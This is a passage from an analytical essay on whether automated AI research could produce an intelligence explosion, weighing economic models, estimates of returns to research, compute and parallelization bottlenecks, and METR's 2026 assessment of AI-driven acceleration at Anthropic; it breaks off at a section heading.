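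In the baseline model, algorithmic efficiency (A) doubles when a new method trains an AI to the same level with half the computation. Efficiency and the computing power used for training (T) together determine how capable the AI is (C). Capable AI then works alongside human researchers (L) to improve efficiency further, which completes the loop. The model holds T and L fixed to test whether the loop could sustain itself without growth in either.

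The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Strengths along a loop multiply. If 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability raises the flow of new improvements by 0.8%, the loop turns 1% more efficiency into 0.4% more improvements. Past discoveries also affect new ones directly. They may open the way to further discoveries, or they may have used up the easy ones. The condition for what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration is:

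direct effect of A on new improvements + (effect of A on C × effect of C on new improvements) > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. When efficiency is 1% higher, the flow of improvements has to be 1% larger to keep percentage growth the same, and more than 1% larger to raise it. In older industries such as agriculture and semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research.

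Good assumed that the sum exceeds 1 when he wrote "unquestionably." The condition doesn't require AI to do all the research, so a loop that includes people could also meet it.

### How far below the threshold?

To put numbers in, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as a product of three factors, which must exceed 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

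The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The group uses a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that efficiency triples every year. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the group assumes that research effort also triples every year, which gives a return of 1.

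The group measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, each extra point has corresponded to roughly 15% more training computation, and the group assumes that a 15% gain in efficiency would also add one point.

The remaining unknown is how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable. The group has "almost no evidence" on this, so it calculates how large the increase would have to be for the loop to break even. Gaining one ECI point takes 15% more efficiency, which takes 15% more research effort if the return to research is 1. The loop therefore breaks even if a company can do 15% more research when its AI improves by one point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached break-even if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

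The group then makes a rough comparison between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. With that figure, the three factors multiply to about 0.56, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. The group thinks the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

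This result is much closer to the threshold than Naam's factor of five to ten. The table shows how it changes with other figures the group cites. Naam did not do this calculation, and he may have arrived at his range differently.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Gain in productivity over 16 points | Share of research effort that gains | Strength of the loop | Times too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
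| 3× | 4× | All | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 3× | 2× | All | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 3× | 1.4× | All | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 3× | 4× | One third | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 3× | 2× | One third | 0.09 | 10.7 |
| 10× | 4× | All | 1.18 | Above the threshold |

The gains of 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey. The one-third share comes from Ben Cottier and colleagues, who estimated that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. AI that makes researchers four times as productive doesn't give them four times as many chips for their experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that labour is only part of research. With this share and a gain of two to four times, the loop is 5.3 to 10.7 times too weak, almost exactly Naam's range.

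The answer depends most on how much a more capable AI adds to research as a whole. That assumption alone changes the result sixfold between the first and fifth rows. The speed of algorithmic progress changes it only about twofold, but this is enough to cross the threshold in the last row. The tenfold figure is a later estimate by Ho that covers all stages of training, whereas the threefold figure covers only pretraining, the first and most general stage. Published figures can therefore support either verdict, although the result above the threshold relies on a productivity gain that the group itself doubts.

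Even a loop below the threshold amplifies progress that comes from elsewhere. New researchers or chips lead to better AI, which leads to a smaller round of further improvement, and so on. At a strength of 0.56, the rounds add up to about 2.3 times the original gain (1 + 0.56 + 0.31 + …), so feedback more than doubles the long-run pace that extra people and chips would produce. If the loop is five to ten times too weak, as Naam estimates, its strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the total is only 1.1 to 1.25 times the original gain. The two estimates therefore differ on how much feedback speeds up progress now, as well as on what happens in the future.

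### Signs that the loop is strengthening

Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is getting stronger, which an average over 16 points can hide. Suppose productivity rose by half over the first ten points and made the rest of its fourfold gain over the last six. The average would still be 9% a point, but productivity would have risen by nearly 18% with each of the last six points, which is above the threshold. This split is hypothetical, and nobody outside the companies has the data to calculate the real one.

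Some evidence suggests that recent gains are larger. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The group thinks this growth shows that AI has become much more valuable in research. But it also means that research effort has been growing faster than the group's calculation assumes. Unless algorithms have been improving faster too, the return to research has fallen below 1.

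The loop could also cross the threshold and later fall back below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". This could happen because AI might be best at improving parts of the process with limited room for improvement. For example, if the code that runs on the chips already uses half their capacity, even a very capable AI can at most double its efficiency.

The baseline model leaves out Altman's capital loop, in which AI earns money that buys more chips. The group includes the loop in an extended model, where it makes the threshold easier to reach, but does not quantify it. There is little evidence for the loop. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still supply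 most of the money they spend.

### Full automation and the returns to research effort

All these figures come from a loop in which people still do much of the work, so they can't directly settle Naam's larger question of whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would become a runaway process. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the hypothesis that it would, once AI systems can handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing new models.

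Researchers usually analyse this case using the returns to research effort, or r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far (cumulative research input) doubles. If r is 2, doubling total research doubles efficiency twice. If r is 0.5, total research must quadruple for efficiency to double.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. But each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Since twice as many researchers share that work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last.

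At r = 1, the factor is 1, so every doubling takes the same time. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work as the last and takes 1.35 times as long. At r = 1.2, each needs 1.78 times as much work and takes 0.89 times as long. The table shows how many months after the start each doubling would be complete if the first took 12 months.

| Doublings completed | Efficiency (start = 1) | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
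|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 28 | 24 | 23 |
| 3 | 8 | 50 | 36 | 32 |
| 5 | 32 | 119 | 60 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 642 | 120 | 75 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 13,162 | 240 | 99 |

With r below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop. At r = 0.7, software would be 32 times as efficient after ten years, but the twentieth doubling would not finish for nearly 1,100 years. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 110 months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

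Growth could not literally become infinite, because r has to fall below 1 once software nears its physical limits. Training time is also a constraint, since at r = 1.2 the thirteenth doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run takes today. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues more generally that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time each cycle of the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. But software would already be about 4,000 times as efficient by the start of that thirteenth doubling, less than seven years in.

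If r were only slightly above 1, progress would hardly count as an explosion. At r = 1.05, again assuming the first doubling takes 12 months, progress would take almost 28 years to become ten times as fast. At r = 1.2, it would take a little over eight years.

### Estimates of r

The most important published estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used historical data from three subfields of AI research to get central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only one lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill don't think such data can settle the question, and they attribute the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

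*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on these estimates and discusses their weaknesses. One weakness is that the estimates of r use training efficiency. The argument that better software allows more AI researchers works best for inference efficiency, which determines how many copies of a system a given set of chips can run. More efficient training leads to a more capable AI rather than more copies of the same one, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is equivalent to.

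The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some improvements credited to software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If the stock of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical estimates.

Other omissions bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better use of tools. They also don't account for the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot, in which case treating a more capable AI as extra staff would understate its value. The measure of labour is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill counted the distinct authors who had published papers in each field. Their estimates therefore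 depend on how they defined the field and could be too high or too low.

### Tenfold progress in a year and a half

Chan and his co-authors, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion. They add that this conclusion rests on limited data and simplified models. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less, which doesn't require growth to become infinite.

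Their calculation treats r as the ratio λ/β, where λ describes how the rate of discovery responds to more researchers and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A β of 1.01 means that after each doubling of efficiency, the same number of researchers can produce only about half the percentage growth they did before. Even so, r is nearly 1.4, so Garicano and Imas could be right that ideas are getting harder to find, and an explosion could still happen.

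At full automation, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues put the current doubling time for training efficiency at 4.5 months and calculate that these doublings would take about 17 months in total. After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

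The λ of 1.40 is questionable because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, which would put λ below 1. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. With r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

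The formula also fails at the scale of full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. Current models use about 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If an expert-level AI needed no more computing power than current models, OpenAI could have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. With a λ of 1.40, the formula implies that going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would make discovery about 400,000 times faster, which isn't credible. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, and that some problems have to be solved one after another however many researchers there are.

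Their 17-month figure doesn't include any such jump, because it starts from today's pace. It also leaves out limits imposed by computing power and data, and they call the evidence on those limits mixed.

### Why similar models give different verdicts

The papers by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues use nearly the same condition but apply it to different moments. The two groups are not rivals, and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r with Ho, is also one of Cunningham's co-authors.

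In Cunningham's three-factor version, full automation would change how research effort responds to better AI. If doubling software efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers, and research effort doubles with them, then effort rises by 1% for every 1% gain in efficiency. Two of the three factors then multiply to 1, so the loop sustains itself if the third, the return to research (r), is greater than 1. On the group's figures, those two factors currently multiply to at most 0.56.

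This weakens Naam's argument considerably. If the loop's strength today is between 0.1 and 0.2, full automation would make it five to ten times as strong, enough to close the entire gap he describes. His estimate is good evidence that no explosion is under way, but much weaker evidence that full automation would not start one. He could rule that out only if r were below 1, or if extra AI researchers contributed much less than one would expect from their number, for example because they had to wait for chips to run experiments.

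The papers also use different returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues assume a value of 1, which at full automation would put the loop exactly on the boundary between fading and accelerating. Chan and colleagues use values averaging about 1.4. With that figure, the strength of today's loop would be 0.78 instead of 0.56. (The comparison is rough, because Cunningham's figure counts computing power as part of research effort and Ho and Whitfill's counts only people.)

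The sources hardly differ about the present. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are "likely approaching" it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their claim is not a second measurement. It depends on the same survey of Anthropic's staff and on the reasonable but unmeasured assumption that recent gains are larger than the average. If AI adds as little to research as Naam's figure implies, the threshold is still some way off.

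Companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the labs, what share of research breakthroughs comes from AI, and how spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They would also like randomised trials in which some teams get more researchers and others more computing power. Trials are expensive, so as a substitute they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

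## Can computing power or the division of work hold research back?

A laboratory that had automated all its research would still need chips to run experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for each of its 1,000 human researchers to run one experiment a day. If it replaced them with a million AI researchers and kept the same chips, each AI researcher would get one experiment every 1,000 days, or nearly three years. The wait would be even longer because the AI researchers would also need chips to run on.

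Chan's calculation, in which software progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months, leaves out this problem because it counts only researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns of the same gap in simple models of self-improvement. If progress depends partly on experiments, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing power those experiments need, these models overstate the case for an explosion.

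But the million researchers could use those 1,000 days to think harder about which experiment to run, try their ideas on small models first, or work out some answers without any experiment. Whether computing power holds research back depends on how far extra thought can make up for missing experiments.

### Elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input sets a ceiling on output. At σ = 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

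The usual formula is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weights on computing power (K) and labour (L), research output is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If the stock of chips stays fixed at K = 1 while labour (L) grows, the formula for output simplifies to 2L/(L + 1) at σ = 0.5 and to (½ + ½√L)² at σ = 2. At σ = 1, where the general formula is undefined, output is √L.

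| Labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Unlimited labour at most doubles output at σ = 0.5, while a hundredfold rise in labour raises output about 30 times at σ = 2. But the last three columns hardly differ when labour doubles, so a company that has doubled its staff has learned little about the effect of having ten thousand times as many researchers.

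The column for σ = 0.5 is Amdahl's law in another form. Half the work gets no faster, so the whole can at most double in speed. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If labour's weight is a third, roughly the share of researchers' pay in the cost of training AI models, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 drops from 2 to 1.5.

Research output has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but the ceiling can be high enough to allow an enormous acceleration. At σ = 0.9, with equal weights, the ceiling is 512 times the original output, and a millionfold rise in labour would raise output to about 88 times its original level.

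In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones says that how much AI can speed up a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's formula includes the first two but assumes a value for the strength of the bottlenecks, which the elasticity allows to vary.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for AI that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips, once it can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, an explosion occurs if r, the return to research effort, is above 1, and computing power doesn't affect this condition. If σ is below 1, additional AI researchers eventually contribute almost nothing. An explosion would then require each improvement in software to make further percentage gains easier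 to find. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight. With equal weights, the r of nearly 1.4 that Chan and colleagues use would fall to about 0.7, which is too low for an explosion. This figure is rough because the historical estimates of r don't separate labour cleanly from computing power. Even a moderate difficulty in replacing experiments with thought could therefore prevent an explosion.

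### What four companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu, economists at MIT and Yale, tried to estimate σ from the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek combined staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix that gets its research done, so σ can be inferred from how the mix changes when prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and a company responds by using 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2. If the company doesn't change its mix, σ is 0.

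Whitfill and Wu's dataset has only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, and chip rental prices and training computation come from Epoch AI. They took some of the wages from financial statements and pieced together the rest from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

They analysed these data in two ways. The baseline version uses raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so chips and researchers look like strong substitutes. The second version uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, calculated as its research computing divided by its training computing, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers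 would add nothing unless the company could also run more experiments at that scale.

The two versions disagree because they pair the same spending with opposite price trends. In the first, a given amount of computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, yet the share of spending that went on wages fell. Companies bought so much more computation that it seems to have been replacing labour. The second version uses the price of an experiment at full scale, which rose because the largest models grew faster than computation became cheaper. If the price of computation falls to a tenth while the largest training run uses 1,000 times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs 100 times as much as before. Companies were therefore spending a growing share of their money on something that was becoming more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without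 it.

The second estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They set it at one third of training computing for every company in every year, a ratio taken from a report by the news outlet The Information on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumes that the number of full-scale experiments stayed constant, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much. It also puts training computing on both sides of the equation. In effect, the regression then tests whether companies with a given amount of training computing employed fewer people when wages rose relative to chip prices. The results show no clear sign that they did, but this is weak evidence that nothing can replace an experiment.

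The baseline elasticity of 2.58 is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. With only data from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. With a different way of calculating computing costs, it falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively similar across all these checks, but in their model an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling, unlike the baseline.

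Both versions also describe a period when people are assumed to have done all the research. A company's growth from a hundred researchers to a thousand provides little evidence about what would happen if it grew from a thousand to a million, especially if the new researchers think differently from the old ones.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Which of the two versions is right depends mostly on whether the computing power needed for a useful experiment grows in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can trust a new training method only after testing it near full scale, the second version is right, and an explosion from software alone looks implausible. If tests that use little computing power remain informative as models grow, the baseline is closer to the truth.

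Chan and colleagues find evidence on both sides. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs with scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors decline as the model, its data and its computing power grow. But some ideas, including the transformer, show their value only at large scale, so a laboratory that tested only small models might have passed over the transformer.

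Small experiments raise the limit that computing power puts on research, but they don't remove it. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, a company can run 1,000 times as many tests, but that gain happens only once. Whitfill and Wu note that any fixed ratio leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. To keep research accelerating on the same chips, AI researchers would have to keep reducing the necessary scale, to a ten-thousandth, then a hundred-thousandth. General improvements in efficiency don't help in the second version, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full-scale training runs by the same proportion.

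AI researchers might also choose their experiments better, a skill known in the field as research taste. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental taste of AI systems with that of human experts, estimates that the systems' taste doubles with every 4.6-point gain on Epoch's capabilities index. Better taste yields more progress from each unit of experimental computing power, so it helps even when the number of chips is fixed.

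In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, improvements in taste alone can make each doubling of AI's contribution to research arrive sooner than the last. This happened in 51% of simulations when taste took about 8 points to double, and in 88% when it took 4.6 points.

Taste also affects the loop that Cunningham and colleagues measured, but they left it out when they estimated that research effort rises 9% per point on the index, short of the 15% needed to break even. Taste's doubling every 4.6 points is also about 15% per point, but it applies only to the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. If that share were a little over 40%, the two effects together would reach the break-even threshold.

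I would not lean on that sum.

The 9% is probably too high. It rests on reports from Anthropic staff, who may already have counted better choices of experiment. *TasteVal* also measures only some components of taste and has to make assumptions about the rest.

Observations from inside the companies could eventually replace such calculations. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. However, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

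### Dividing research among a million researchers

More chips would not remove every delay. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a large number of researchers can also run out of ways to divide the work.

He starts by distinguishing goods from ideas. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same thing twice. A laboratory that doubles its researchers and equipment may not produce twice as many useful ideas, because if both halves discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the research into different useful tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results.

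Standard growth models allow for some duplication of work among researchers. Doubling the number of researchers might make progress only 40% faster, but each further doubling would speed it up by another 40%, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines a factory where robots make robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds.

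His model therefore adds an input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever helps researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. A good simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. The effective amount of research is the smaller of the raw research input and the amount this technology can absorb.

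What happens after automation depends on how quickly that ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the research input, the standard models are right. If it rises more slowly than the input but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs, only later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

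Trammell's report doesn't estimate how many years the delay would last, and he says that researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. A variation on Chan's calculation shows how much that rate matters. If twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, but only if the number who can usefully work at once doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. If that number grows by only 80% each time, and the ceiling limits research from the start, the same speed-up takes about four years. If it grows by 65%, progress hardly speeds up at all.

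The four-year case might never finish either. It requires efficiency to double about 26 times, an 80-million-fold gain, and software could reach its physical limits well before that.

AI research can speed up only so much because some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each one. For long training runs, Chan and colleagues mention that developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training or by finding more efficient training methods. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

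The other feature is coordination. A million AI researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and agree on which directions deserve more effort. AI systems have advantages here because new copies can start with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell thinks the switch from people to machines could therefore bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together.

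But identical copies make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, perhaps more varied than human teams. He also expects individual AI systems to become more intelligent and develop better research taste, neither of which requires a larger team.

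Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to how confidently forecasters date it. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. The results would show the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change it. Unlike the historical estimates of r, such an experiment could separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problems.

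### Chips, power and data centres

Computing power is fixed in most of these models, but companies are adding to it very quickly. Chan and colleagues report that frontier AI companies are investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined.

That growth requires data centres, which need processors, memory chips to supply them with data, electricity, and a grid connection or their own generators. These inputs are close to perfect complements, as in the σ = 0 column of the table, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. The scarcest input limits growth, and which input is scarcest can change from one year to the next. Politics can also restrict supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Economist article of June 2026 with the headline "America's data-centre backlash puts the AI boom at risk".

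A lasting slowdown in the growth of computing power is much more serious than a one-time loss. Suppose a company's stock of chips grows at the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year and it suddenly loses half of them. If growth continues at that rate, the company regains its earlier level in about seven months. If it instead keeps all its chips but growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, after three years it has 3.4 times its present stock rather than 36 times. A late grid connection for one data centre is like the one-time loss, while a shortage that lasts for years and affects every new data centre slows growth.

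Even a very large factory can limit how fast computing capacity grows. Altman's planned factory would add a gigawatt a week, or 52 gigawatts a year. Starting from nothing, total capacity would double in the second year, grow by half in the third and by a third in the fourth. To keep the growth rate from falling, he would have to keep building more factories.

How much a shortage of chips slows AI progress depends on σ. If thought can replace experiments, the shortage matters less as AI researchers improve. If it can't, research grows only as fast as computing power. Suppose r is 1, so that software efficiency rises in proportion to the total research done so far, and research effort has been tripling every year. If effort then stops growing because the stock of chips is fixed, efficiency rises by about 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third, compared with a tripling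 each year before. If the stock instead grows enough for effort to rise 1.5-fold a year, efficiency growth settles at 50% a year.

AI could also speed up the supply of chips by helping to design them and, with better robots, to manufacture them. However, Chan and colleagues note that manufacturing and construction usually take years.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the feedback loops together, including the one in which higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and Trammell's criticism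 that such models leave out the difficulty of dividing research presumably applies. Still, a shortage of chips in the first year or two would not rule out their scenario, because six years is long enough to build more data centres.

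## METR's assessment of acceleration inside Anthropic

Models of AI self-improvement depend on figures that AI companies keep private, such as how fast their unreleased systems are improving. In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders see many of its own figures. A small team from METR studied them from 12 August to 29 October and reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. This finding is the strongest evidence against the view that practical obstacles keep AI from speeding up its own development. However, readers have to take much of it on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had persuaded the team.

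### Access and redactions

According to the list Zvi quotes, the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's training efficiency, the computing power used for training in each domain, internal staff surveys, headcounts, counts of code changes and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

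In return, Anthropic could delete anything non-public from the published report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had deleted material and whether a finding depended on it. The team submitted about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the deletions make the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster".

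That is a reasonable ground for secrecy if the acceleration is real. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company has methods worth keeping secret. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models.

Zvi takes the redactions to mean that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Seeing all the evidence might therefore leave a reader either more convinced or more confused.

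METR started from the view that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Most of those who worked on the assessment came to believe that the pace of progress had doubled, although the team still disagreed about it.

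### What "twice as fast" means

The report gives two similar numbers, the first of which is a measurement of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Since October 2025, they have gained points on the AECI, the company's own capabilities index, at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by the journalists Chan and Huamani, quotes the comparison in years: Anthropic's models progressed as much in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

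The second number is a judgement based partly on evidence that readers can't see. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

A doubled pace is a bigger change than it may sound. With each point on Epoch's index worth about 15% more training computation, a developer whose models gain 15 points a year is improving them as much as if it had used eight times the computation each year. At 30 points a year, the equivalent is about 66 times. In other words, doubling the pace squares the yearly factor. (Anthropic's index may have a different scale, but the squaring would apply there too.)

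METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, at least for the computing power Anthropic used in training. That had been growing rapidly all along, and its growth did not speed up enough to account for the change.

### How much the figure depends on the method

The interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysing the scores. Other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and the estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers.

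| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with before |
| 1.7 | The figure Anthropic had published earlier, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 | The acceleration with other developers' models included |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's judgement from all the evidence, for well-specified tasks |

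At 1.1 there would be little to explain. At 2.9, Anthropic would have packed almost three years of its earlier progress into one.

A slow baseline raises the acceleration ratio, and METR lists unusually slow progress from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons it might be overstating the acceleration. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than its record in those years suggests, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

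A company that is catching up also improves faster than the field. If the best models in the world gain 15 points a year, a company that starts the year seven points behind them and finishes level gains 22, about one and a half times as many, without any new source of progress. Catching up could help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. But if AI speeds up research most at the company that uses the strongest internal models for it, an industry average will understate the effect at that company.

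The restriction to well-specified tasks is harder to correct for. Chan and Huamani describe these as tasks that a program or a language model can grade, unlike "messy" ones. Developers train their models heavily on gradable tasks, so scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness for messy work. METR gives this as another reason the estimate may be too high. It also gives reasons the estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the fact that AECI gains have sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

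### Anthropic's own threshold

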